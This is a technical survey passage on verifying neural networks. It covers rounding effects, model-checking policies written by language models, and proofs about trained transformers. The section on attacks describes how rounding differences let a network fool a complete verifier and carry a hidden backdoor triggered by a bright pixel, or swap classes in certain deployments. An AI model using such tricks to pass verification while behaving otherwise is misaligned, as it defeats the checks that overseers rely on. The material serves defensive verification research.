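Default precision settings can change a network's decisions. PyTorch uses TF32 for convolutions by default on graphics cards that support it. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, this default changed the decisions of 11 of 60 game-playing networks that language models had written, on 355 of 3,666 moves. In a separate comparison, written networks solved 70% of their starting positions in full float32 and 56% in TF32.

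Lehmann attributes the changed decisions to large weights and exact cancellations. A written network may multiply a signal by a large number to turn a unit fully on or off, then rely on two large terms cancelling exactly. If rounding changes one of them slightly, they leave a remainder that later layers can amplify. The networks in *Spec2Weights* also use exact cancellation, but the exactness condition guarantees that it works in float32.

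Ties between moves are another weak point, because even the smallest rounding difference can change which move is chosen. Lehmann compared two float32 implementations on 3,513 decisions and found that they agreed on 99.7%. All the disagreements were ties. The tic-tac-toe certificate avoids this by following every tied move.

### Attacks on verified networks

An attacker can exploit differences in rounding between a verifier and the running network. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) constructs a small network with a unit that computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The running network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The verifier MIPVerify adds the terms in a different order and gets 0, because even 64-bit numbers have only 53 significant binary digits. It therefore wrongly concludes that the network assigns every input to the same class.

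MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 8,500 combinations of settings, with each of three commercial or open-source solvers. Zombori and colleagues then used the trick to hide a backdoor in a handwritten-digit classifier. A slightly bright pixel in the top left corner triggers it. The huge weight is easy to spot, but spreading it over 50 layers reduces each weight to about 2. With the weight spread out this way, the verifier was still wrong about the small network more than 95% of the time.

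Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can also invalidate guarantees about ordinary trained networks. They trained small image classifiers and used MIPVerify to find images for which it certified that no change within a set limit could alter the classification. They darkened each image until it only just passed verification. Then they looked for a permitted change that brought the network almost to its decision boundary, and tried tiny random adjustments until rounding altered the classification.

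This worked in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 32 images from each of two data sets and five ways of computing convolutions. All five had failures, and Winograd convolution was the worst, with 25 on the 32 color images. Jia and Rinard warn that proving a claim for a slightly larger limit than the one reported is not a reliable fix, since nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough.

Some verifiers account for their own rounding errors, so the trick with ω does not work on them. But many of these verifiers prove a statement about the network in exact arithmetic, while the deployed network has rounding errors of its own. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, argue that a network can be built to behave as verified in exact arithmetic and in most deployments, yet swap its two classes in a deployment that adds numbers in a particular order or precision.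 A proof about the exact network cannot rule this out, even if the verifier accounts for its own rounding errors.

As one remedy, Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and internal values to multiples of fixed steps and rounding away any small error. Constructed networks with whole-number weights already have this structure, which is an advantage over trained ones. Another remedy is to specify the deployed arithmetic completely, which the ONNX format does not do. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, its documentation describes convolution in one sentence and refers readers to other software for details of several operations. A working group has begun to define a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems.

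### How soft attention adds error

Compiled transformers have a further problem even when nothing is rounded, because softmax still gives some weight to the positions a head should ignore. If the correct position scores at least g more than each of the n − 1 others, the others together get less than (n − 1)e⁻ᵍ of the weight. If the values the head reads lie between 0 and 1, the error in the result is also less than this.

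To keep the error below some tolerance δ, it is therefore enough that

g ≥ ln((n − 1)/δ)

The necessary gap grows with the logarithm of the length. With a tolerance of 1/4, it is 8.3 for a thousand positions and 15.2 for a million.

Yes-or-no values, stored as 0 or 1, can be off by as much as 1/4 and still be corrected. Yang, Strobl and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, correct them with two ReLU units that compute 2 ReLU(x − 1/4) − 2 ReLU(x − 3/4). The result is 0 for any x up to 1/4 and 1 for any x from 3/4 upward, so errors do not build up from layer to layer.

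Counting needs more accuracy. The sorting program compiled by Lindner and colleagues computes a count w from the fraction 1/(1 + w). For counts near n, neighboring fractions differ by about 1/n², so the error must stay below half of that. This requires a gap of about ln(2n³), or 21 for a thousand positions. Tracr's gap of at least 50 is more than enough for both purposes.

However, no fixed gap is enough for every input length. Yang and colleagues cite a theorem by Hahn about soft-attention transformers with fixed weights, bounded position vectors and sufficiently smooth other operations. In these transformers, changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. A construction can avoid this limit by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the length or by letting the position vectors grow. A compiler that fixes a maximum length,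 as Tracr does, only needs a gap large enough for that length.

Some score patterns avoid the dependence on length. If the score falls by at least g with every step away from the correct position, the unwanted weights shrink geometrically. Yang and colleagues show that the error is then at most 4e⁻ᵍ times the largest value, for any n. To retrieve entry i, Percepta's interpreter scores each entry j as 2ij − j², which has this pattern once the scores are multiplied by g.

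But these scores grow with the square of the position, so rounding becomes a problem again. The magnitudes of the terms 2ij and j² add up to as much as 3i², so the exactness condition covers the lookup only up to entry 2,364. In a float32 calculation that rounds after every operation, entries 4,096 and 4,097 get the same score when the head looks up entry 4,097, so even hard attention could not distinguish them.

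Rounding can also help. Softmax implementations normally subtract the largest score before taking exponentials, and float32 rounds e⁻¹⁰⁴ to zero. If the unwanted positions score at least 104 below the largest score, their weights are exactly zero, and soft attention becomes hard attention. A proof could use this, but it would then depend on how the software computes the exponential.

### What must accompany a certified network

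A certified network needs a statement of its domain and number format, along with a check that rejects inputs outside the domain, since the network itself gives no warning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list what happens outside each domain and a cheap way to detect it:

| Network | Result outside the domain | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Day of week | Some weekday, even for an impossible date | Validate the date |
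| Sudoku | An incomplete grid counts as invalid | Count the filled cells |
| Hydrogen counter | An atom with too many bonds gets no hydrogen | Compare its bonds with the permitted number |
| Gene finder | Unknown letters count as "not in a gene" | Allow only A, C, G and T |
| Income tax | The error grows with income | Flag incomes above $2 million |
| Shortest paths | Distances above 4,096 become 4,096 | Flag an output of 4,096 |

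Most of these checks examine the input, but the shortest-path check has to use the output, because finding out whether a distance exceeds 4,096 is the problem the network solves. The check is also conservative. It flags a node whose distance is exactly 4,096, even though the answer is correct, and a node that no path reaches.

None of these checks can detect the wrong number format, but a test at startup can catch some cases. For the shortest-path network, a graph with a single edge of length 5 is enough to detect float16 or bfloat16. Passing this test does not prove that later operations will all use float32, so whoever deploys the network also has to lock the software settings, including those for TF32 and Winograd convolution.

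## Checking a written policy against a safety requirement

The certificates for card numbers and shortest paths compare each output with the one correct answer. A network that controls something often has no single correct output, and a bad action may not cause harm until many steps later. A proof therefore has to cover the network together with its environment.

### Environments, policies and requirements

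A Markov decision process models an environment by listing its possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy picks one action for every state. A network can serve as a policy if it takes the state as input and has one output per action, and the action with the largest output is chosen. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, chance alone determines what happens next, and the process becomes a Markov chain.

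Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a notation for requirements on such chains. For a robot, one requirement might be

P≥0.99(¬collision U goal)

The U stands for "until", so with probability at least 0.99, the robot must not collide with anything until it reaches its goal. A robot that stands still forever violates the requirement because it never arrives.

Suppose the robot can choose between two routes. The short route leads to the goal with probability 0.95 and to a collision with probability 0.05, so it fails the requirement. On the long route, each attempt reaches the goal with probability 0.895, ends in a collision with probability 0.005, and otherwise returns the robot to the start. If the robot always takes the long route, its success probability p satisfies p = 0.895 + 0.1p, so p ≈ 0.994, which meets the requirement.

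A probabilistic model checker does the same for larger models. It sets up one equation for each state the policy can reach and solves the equations together. Simulation would only estimate the probability from a sample of runs.

### From a rule to weights

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of such policies. As in the Loom interpreter, the difference between two ReLU units shows whether a whole number has reached a threshold. A unit in the next layer can check whether several such conditions all hold.

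Take the rule "if f₁ is at least 3 and f₂ is at least 2, take action a". The first layer needs four units:

- u₁ = ReLU(f₁ − 2) and u₂ = ReLU(f₁ − 3)
- u₃ = ReLU(f₂ − 1) and u₄ = ReLU(f₂ − 2)

The second layer needs one, v = ReLU(u₁ − u₂ + u₃ − u₄ − 1). It is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise:

| f₁ | f₂ | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | u₄ | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
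| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A weight of 100 from v to the output for action a then makes that output the largest whenever the rule applies, provided the other outputs stay well below 100. The construction relies on whole numbers. With f₁ = 2.5 and f₂ = 2, v would be 0.5 instead of 0 or 1.

### Writing, repairing and checking

Gross's pipeline has three steps. In the first, a language model receives the environment's exact definition, the requirement, a description in plain English and the shape of the network. It returns all the weights, notes on what the units do, and 5 to 20 sample states with the action the weights are meant to produce in each. The pipeline then runs the network on these states. If the actions differ from the intended ones, the weights do not implement the intended policy, and the language model has to try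 again.

In the optional second step, the model checker Storm computes the optimal actions in each state. The language model is then given up to 200 states in which its network chooses a non-optimal action, and it edits the network's weights. This repeats for up to five rounds, and the pipeline keeps the most accurate network.

In the third step, a tool called COOL-MC builds the Markov chain. It runs the network in the initial state, adds every state that the chosen action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. Storm then computes the probability that the requirement holds. If the probability is too low, the language model receives it with a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated episode, and edits the weights again.

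If the network picks an unavailable action, COOL-MC substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. Storm's result depends on this substitution, so anyone who deploys the network has to include it.

Gross tested the pipeline with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, with three runs per language model on each task. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice with four holes in it. In the taxi task, a single job can use up a full tank of fuel, so the taxi has to refuel along the way. The networks have one or two hidden layers:

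| Task | Weights | States in the model | Best possible probability | Networks that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: reach the goal | 100 | 17 | 0.822 | 6 of 6 |
| Stock market: turn a capital of 5 into 50 | 1,347 | 14,551 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Taxi: finish two jobs | 1,606 | 8,560 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Taxi: finish two jobs with a fuel reserve | 1,606 | 6,880 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Taxi: finish three jobs with a network written for two | 1,606 | 16,496 | 1 | 4 of 6 |

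In the 18 runs on the first three tasks, the first accepted version of the weights was already optimal. The environments are public, so the language models may have seen them in training.

The Frozen Lake result also shows how a model checker can detect an impossible specification, which language models are bad at recognizing. No policy can reach the goal with probability 0.9, because the highest achievable probability is 0.822.

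The two taxi networks that failed at three jobs finish two jobs with probability 1 but all three with probability 0. The number of jobs only determines when an episode ends, so these networks must go wrong after the second job. The check for two jobs stops at that point, so it could not reveal the problem.

### A repair that broke the requirement

The fuel-reserve requirement is that the taxi complete two jobs and keep at least 4 units of fuel whenever it carries a passenger before the second job is done. All six runs met it. However, four of the six networks written only to finish two jobs also met it, so asking for the reserve may have changed the networks less than the perfect score suggests.

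In one run, DeepSeek's first network met the requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. Repairing the network on the dataset raised that share to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. One round of feedback from Storm brought the probability back to 1.

Accuracy counts all states equally, including those the taxi never enters. The first network was wrong in most states, but none of its mistakes broke the requirement on the routes it took. The repaired network was wrong in at most about 110 of the 6,880 states, but a single mistake at a point the taxi always passes is enough to ruin every trip.

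Even 100% accuracy would not be enough. Gross counts an action as optimal if the best possible probability is still achievable afterwards. Driving away from the gas station and straight back always passes this test because leaving the station refills the tank, so a taxi could do this forever with 100% accuracy and never finish a job.

This was the only one of the 24 runs in which Storm's feedback led to a repair, so there is little evidence of how well such repair works on harder tasks. The language models' most common error was a much simpler one, giving the weights the wrong shape. This happened in 40 of their 95 answers, usually because a matrix that should have had 32 rows had one or two too many or too few.

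### How far the guarantee reaches

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) points out that verification results are only as reliable as the model of the environment. In Gross's taxi model, every move outside the gas station uses exactly one unit of fuel. A real taxi could use more in heavy traffic and strand a passenger despite the proof.

Some results are less sensitive to the model than others. In a finite Markov chain, whether a probability is exactly 1 depends only on which events are possible, not on how likely they are. The fuel-reserve result would therefore still hold if the model's probabilities were wrong, but not if the model omitted an event, such as a detour. The 0.822 for Frozen Lake, by contrast, changes if the ice is more or less slippery than assumed.

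A model can allow for uncertainty by giving each probability a range. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent in a corridor whose steps succeed with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. If wind raises this to 0.95 for steps to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for steps to the left, both probabilities fall outside the range, and any guarantee based on the model no longer applies.

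A monitor can detect this by betting against the model. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it by 1.1 after each successful step to the right and by 0.4 after each failed one. If the model is right, the expected factor is at most 0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995, so the wealth should not grow. In the wind, the expected factor is 1.065. An alarm set at a wealth of 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off if the model is correct. In the wind, it would typically take about 70 steps to the right to go off, and the agent would be acting without a valid guarantee during those steps.

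The number of states is a second limit, because COOL-MC has to visit every state the policy can reach. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, used the tool on a laptop with 8 GB of memory to check policies for avoiding moving obstacles on a grid. The check took about 70 minutes on an 11 × 11 grid, which had 1.8 million reachable states. The tool failed on a 12 × 12 grid, which had 3 million.

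The size of the network matters much less than whether the states can be listed. The network in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* has only 253 weights, compared with 1,606 in the taxi network, but a tractor's position and heading vary continuously, so its states cannot be listed. The evidence for that controller comes from simulation, control theory and field tests.

Other proofs avoid listing states by using a quantity whose expected value falls at every step (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*). Suppose a robot moves 0.01 closer to its target with probability 3/4 and slips back by 0.01 otherwise. Its expected distance falls by 0.005 per step, which proves that it eventually arrives with probability 1. This proof also depends on the model, so it no longer holds if the route includes a slope where the robot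 slips more often.

The model checker can also be wrong. *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) gives an example in which the true probability is 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸, but the model checker PRISM, in its default settings, confirms that it is at most 1/2. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, extended Storm to produce certificates that a separate, formally verified program can check. This usually takes less than a minute for models with up to 100,000 states, and Gross's environments are well below that size. The certificates do not cover the step that builds the model from its description.

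Rounding inside the network is less of a problem here than for the certificates in exact arithmetic, because COOL-MC runs the actual network in every reachable state, so its result includes the rounding. Different hardware could still change which action the network picks when two are nearly tied.

### What construction adds

COOL-MC uses only the action the network picks in each state, so it works equally well for trained networks. On the same taxi task, Gross and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning and found that it finishes two jobs with probability 1. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a trained network that chooses maintenance for three bridges. It has four hidden layers of 512 units and about 800,000 weights, some 500 times as many as the written taxi networks. The check covered 27,856 states in 51 seconds and found a 3.55% probability that a bridge fails within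 20 years, although a policy with no failures is possible. The deterioration rates in the model were invented, so the percentage does not apply to real bridges.

In environments this small, the network is unnecessary. Storm has to solve the whole environment to produce the dataset for the second step, so one could turn its results directly into a table of optimal actions.

Trained controllers can also be made easier to repair. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained controllers in a format that translates exactly into a logic circuit. Each controller divides the continuous state space into cells and takes one action per cell. When a safety check fails, the repair procedure searches for earlier actions that would have avoided the danger, then patches the circuit only in the cells concerned. They proved that the procedure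 always ends and that any controller it certifies is safe in the model. A language model's edits to weights are not confined in this way, as the run with 98.4% accuracy shows.

A written network comes with notes that explain it. For example, they might identify a unit that sends the taxi to refuel while it carries a passenger. Gross suggests switching off such a unit and repeating the check to see which requirements depend on the unit, but has not tried this.

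Explanations matter because a policy can achieve a good probability with a poor strategy. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026), a trained policy achieved the best possible survival probability in a model built from about 17,000 patient records, but it based its decisions mainly on earlier doses instead of the patient's current condition. Gross discovered this by removing inputs from the trained network, so this kind of analysis doesn't require a programmatically constructed network, though having one could make it easier.

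Known rules could also extend a proof to environments that are too large to check. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *1–2–3–Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes*, solved small versions of a problem, turned the solutions into decision trees, and applied the trees to much larger versions. The trees mostly performed well, but they had no guarantee at sizes too large for a model checker.

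For the taxi, such a guarantee seems possible. If every weight on the input that counts finished jobs is zero, the network behaves the same way after every job, and so does the environment. If the taxi is also certain to finish its first job, and certain to finish another from every state in which it can complete a job, then by induction it can finish any number. One finite check would cover both conditions. Training rarely produces weights of exactly zero, but COOL-MC can achieve the same effect for a trained network by always giving it the same job count. Gross has not attempted such a proof, and tested only the step from two jobs to three.

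## What can be proved about networks that were trained

COOL-MC can check a trained policy as easily as a written one when the environment has only thousands of states. But most trained networks take inputs too numerous to list, such as images or text, and their weights lack the regularity that kept the computation for the card-number certificate small. Researchers have still proved a good deal about these networks, either with general-purpose verifiers or by restricting how the networks are trained.

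### Bounding every output at once

A verifier for trained networks checks whether any input that meets a precondition gives an unsafe output. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all images whose pixels differ from those of a given image by at most 1%, and an unsafe output would be any change of label. If no such image changes the label, the classifier is locally robust around the given image. Local robustness can be specified without defining what a handwritten 7 looks like, but each check covers only images close to the given one.

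The usual method is bound propagation, which works out the range of values each unit can take, layer by layer. For example, if each input to the three-unit XOR network can take any value from 0 to 1, and s is their sum, then h₁ = s lies between 0 and 2, and h₂ = ReLU(s − 1) lies between 0 and 1. The output is ReLU(h₁ − 2h₂), so these ranges give an upper bound of 2, but the true maximum is 1. The bound is loose because it combines h₁ = 2 with h₂ = 0, although h₁ reaches 2 only when h₂ is 1.

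Better verifiers track such dependencies with linear bounds. ReLU(z) is never less than z/2, so h₂ is at least (s − 1)/2, and h₁ − 2h₂ is at most s − (s − 1) = 1. This bound is exact. Any slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but slopes of 0 and 1 both give 2 again, so the verifier has to search for a good slope.

If no slopes are good enough, the verifier can split the problem into cases. The XOR network's output is s when s is at most 1 and 2 − s when s is larger, so it never exceeds 1. An SMT solver does a similar case analysis with logical conditions. Given enough time, case analysis gives an exact answer for ReLU networks. But each unit whose input can be either positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 50 such units could produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

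Jiang and colleagues summarize what has been proved about how hard verification is. For networks with a fixed number of inputs, verification is NP-complete, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. For transformers, which accept inputs of any length, it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every verification question correctly. Limiting the input length and fixing the number format makes the set of inputs finite, but usually far too large to check one by one.

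These results also apply to constructed networks, but there the verifier only has to check the builder's argument instead of finding one itself, as it must for a trained network.

### What verifiers can handle

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an idea of how much computation verification currently takes. It uses α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines adjustable slopes with case splitting, to study circuits in small vision networks. A circuit is a part of a network that is supposed to account for some behavior by itself. Researchers test a circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and comparing the outputs with those of the full network.

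Most methods make this comparison on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs, and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs over a whole neighborhood. Their search starts from the full network and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the bound still holds. For comparison, they ran the same search with sample inputs, which took less than a second per circuit:

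| Images | Parts kept, sampled search | Parts kept, proved search | Sampled circuits that are robust | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Runway views (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

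All the proved circuits are robust, and they are only slightly larger than the sampled ones. So most circuits that match the network on samples fail to match it on some nearby input. The proofs show that circuit and network agree closely around certain images, but not that either one classifies those images correctly.

A search that removes parts one at a time can also stop too early. Suppose a network computes the XOR of x₂, x₁ and x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing either copy alone makes the output wrong, so the search keeps both, even though removing both would leave the output correct. Hadad and colleagues proved that the search does not stop too early if adding parts to a circuit that meets the guarantee can never make it fail, and they give conditions on the guarantee that ensure this.

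For transformers, the published proofs cover narrower questions. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends bound propagation to attention, so that an observation such as "this head attends mostly to these positions" can be proved for every input in a small neighborhood.

Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025), in *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, look for fixed strings after which a trained transformer's output stays the same whatever text follows. Their algorithm can prove this for every possible continuation up to a given length. The number of continuations grows exponentially with that length, but the running time grows only as about the cube of the length. They tested the algorithm on a single-layer transformer.

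The largest model with a solver-checked circuit is about the size of GPT-2 small (124 million weights), but the circuit is partly constructed. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) first replaced the components that solvers handle badly, such as softmax and layer normalization, which raised the model's loss on web text from 3.13 to 3.21. Somani then looked for circuits that decide which quotation mark or bracket should close a passage. The small circuits were nearly always right on fresh prompts but never exact. For brackets, only a circuit with all 144 attention heads was exact.

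For quotation marks, Somani therefore replaced attention heads with short programs that select positions by fixed rules, and adjusted only the weights applied to those programs' results. The final circuit runs from the embedding through one feed-forward layer and one program to the output. A solver confirmed in 67 seconds that the circuit chooses correctly between single and double quotes on all 1,280 prompts in the domain, and that no change of up to 0.01 in any entry of the final vector alters the choice. The proof does not cover other prompts, other tokens or the original model.

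### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

A proof about a trained network can be much shorter if someone first works out how the network does its task. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each has one attention head, no feed-forward layer and 8,320 weights. The team trained 151 of them and proved lower bounds on their accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs.

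The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, which takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. This gives the network's exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%, so a typical network is wrong on about 13,000 inputs.

The networks all work in roughly the same way. The attention head's score for a number rises by about 1.24 when the number increases by 1, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. The head then copies whatever it attends to. For the input 5, 9, 40, 12, practically all the attention goes to 40.

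The first shortcut relies on attention computing a weighted average. If the network is right when the 5 and the 9 are both replaced by 5, and also when both are replaced by 9, it should be right on the mixture too, because the mixture's result lies between the other two results. So it is enough to check inputs that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value, in every order and proportion. The last number needs separate treatment because the head computes its scores from that position.

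Still shorter proofs avoid going through all these combinations. They use the fact that the scores depend almost entirely on the size of each number, and assume the worst about everything this description leaves out:

| Proof | Operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| At most one other value | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Scores depend on size | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping terms | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

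The regrouping in the last two rows addresses the problem that made the XOR bound loose. Suppose two terms are y and −y, with y between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minima gives a lower bound of 0 − 10 = −10. Moving the part of the second term that depends on y into the first term before taking minima gives the correct answer, 0. In the transformers, choosing which terms to regroup requires knowing which quantities hardly vary.

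Understanding a trained network helps in proving guarantees about it only to the extent that the understanding is complete. The matrix that determines the attention scores is dominated by a single pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, and replacing the matrix with that pattern causes little error. But the matrix is a product of several weight matrices, and simplifying each one separately leaves several small errors. Nobody knows why these errors don't reinforce each other in the real network, so the proof has to cover the case in which they do, and the resulting bound is useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists. A constructed network avoids this problem if its builder can account for every weight.

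Later work has made the explanations more detailed. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies networks that add two numbers and keep the remainder. It shows that their feed-forward layer, which earlier analyses had left unexplained, approximates an integral, and supports this with a formal proof. Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on group operations, which generalize this kind of addition, and found that a better explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

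In all this work, someone had to write a proof by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that approximates the activity in all of a network's layers as a combination of a few features. The proof bounds how far the approximation drifts from the real network. If layer l can magnify a difference by at most Kₗ and the approximation adds a new error δₗ there, the total error satisfies

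εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + δₗ

With K = 2 and δ = 0.01 in every layer, the bound would grow to about 10 after ten layers. On a story-writing model with 33 million weights, the method gives a meaningful bound for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model. Part of the error arises because several features usually influence each unit. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of the influence from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, but the overall bound remained too loose to be useful.

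### Training networks that convert to programs

Another approach is to train only networks that can be converted into programs. Friedman, Wettig and Chen introduced such networks, called Transformer Programs, in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023). Like networks compiled by Tracr, they keep each variable in its own part of the residual stream. Each attention head uses hard attention and reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as the value to copy. It also has a table of which key each query matches. Feed-forward layers are lookup tables.

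One small network learned to continue sequences such as a 1 b 2 b 2 a, where the right answer is 1 because 1 followed the earlier a. The first attention head copies the previous token into a new variable at each position, so the position of the 1 now also holds an a. At the final a, the second head finds a position whose new variable holds an a and copies the 1 from there.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a choice between separate options, such as which variable a head reads, so during training the network uses a mixture of the options. A setting called the temperature falls gradually, which pushes each mixture toward a single option. After training, the most probable option replaces each mixture, and the resulting network becomes a Python program that computes the same function.

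The best Transformer Programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks from the RASP paper, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. On the other two, they reached 98.4% for a counting task and 75.7% for ranking tokens by frequency. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer inputs and more symbols. On a practical task, finding names in news sentences, a Transformer Program had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false names) of 76.1, against 70.5 for an ordinary transformer.

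Friedman and colleagues attribute most failures to training, because a person can write a Transformer Program that is always right for many of the tasks. Even successful programs can be strange. One sorting program is about 300 lines long. One of its heads favors a 1 near the start of the output if the input contains a 1, and a 4 later on if the input contains a 4.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, checked whether such programs are correct, counting an answer as right only if every token in it was right. The best frequency-ranking program got 83% of tokens right but only 16% of complete answers.

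One program counted how often each symbol occurs in the input and made no errors on its test set. The solver Z3 found that when the input contains seven copies of the symbol 4, the program gives the count as six. The program's code shows that it counts to seven correctly but cannot output 7, because no training example had needed that answer. Another program trained in the same way was wrong on 42 of the 335,922 possible inputs, and each of those 42 contains six or seven copies of some symbol.

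Lee and colleagues then added examples with large counts and trained five new networks. All five were right on all 335,922 inputs. This is a certificate for networks found by gradient descent, and it shows that exact guarantees do not require constructed weights. For sorting, addition, frequency ranking and counting equally frequent symbols, the team also changed the training examples, sometimes along with the size of the network. The small gain on two types of bracket came from a deeper network instead, and the results for reversal and one type of bracket are the original ones. These are the best results before and after, with the outcome of the search for errors in the final version:

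| Task | Complete answers right before | After | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each symbol | 100% | 100% | No |
| Sort | 100% | 100% | No |
| Count symbols that are equally frequent | 97.5% | 100% | No |
| Reverse | 99.8% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Match one type of bracket | 98.6% | 98.6% | Yes |
| Match two types of bracket | 95.8% | 96.5% | Yes |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 16.5% | 57.6% | Yes |
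| Add, with position labels | 39.7% | 84.2% | Yes |
| Add | 2.7% | 76.3% | Yes |

The addition tasks use only one- or two-digit numbers. The later frequency-ranking figure comes from a different test set and from the network before its final conversion, so it may overstate the improvement.

Converting a trained network into a program can lower its accuracy. Partway through training, one addition network solved 90.5% of problems while it still used mixtures, but the program extracted from it then solved only 14.2%. After further training toward discrete choices, the network finished at 56.1%. On the task of counting equally frequent symbols, all five networks exceeded 99.89% at some point, but only one was still perfect at the end. Only one of five sorting networks passed the exhaustive check.

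Verification can still be slow after a network is converted to a program. For the equal-frequency task, Z3 took about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven, including a start marker, and did not finish length eight in eight hours. Running the program on every input of length eight completed the check. The converted program may also be hard to understand. The frequency-ranking programs have more than 2,000 lines, and Lee and colleagues could explain individual mistakes but not the whole algorithm.

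Jiang and colleagues search for C-RASP programs without using a neural network. They use simulated annealing, which makes small random edits and keeps those that improve the program, along with a decreasing share of those that don't. When an exact reference program is available, a model checker compares each candidate with it on strings of every length. If the checker finds a string on which they differ, that string becomes a new example and the search continues.

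For balanced brackets, searching with examples alone produced a program that was right on 99.5% of test strings. With the model checker, the search found a provably exact program after 21 rounds and about 70 seconds. This combined method succeeded within its time limit for 15 of 18 formal languages. It cannot work for parity, because C-RASP cannot express it.

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (ICML 2025) applies a similar restriction to networks that run graph algorithms. After each step, every node must be in one of a fixed set of states, and quantities such as edge lengths pass through a separate channel. The networks learn from every intermediate step of a known algorithm. Only finitely many combinations of states can occur, so checking each one can prove a trained network correct on graphs of any size, much like the certificate for the maze network.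 But this training requires the complete algorithm, and anyone who has it could construct the network without training.

### Recovering a program from finished weights

If someone could turn a trained network into a program, ordinary software verification would apply to it. Two language models did this for the Breakout network that Astra wrote, but that network's weights are far more regular than those of a trained network.

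Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to translate transformer weights back into RASP programs. They generated 533,000 random programs, compiled them with Tracr, and trained the decompiler on the resulting pairs of weights and programs. On 1,000 new programs, the decompiler reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its outputs behaved like the original. The programs have only 5 to 12 lines, and the decompiler is about a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles. Thurnherr and Riesen did not test it on trained weights, which are dense and irregular, whereas Tracr's are mostly zero.

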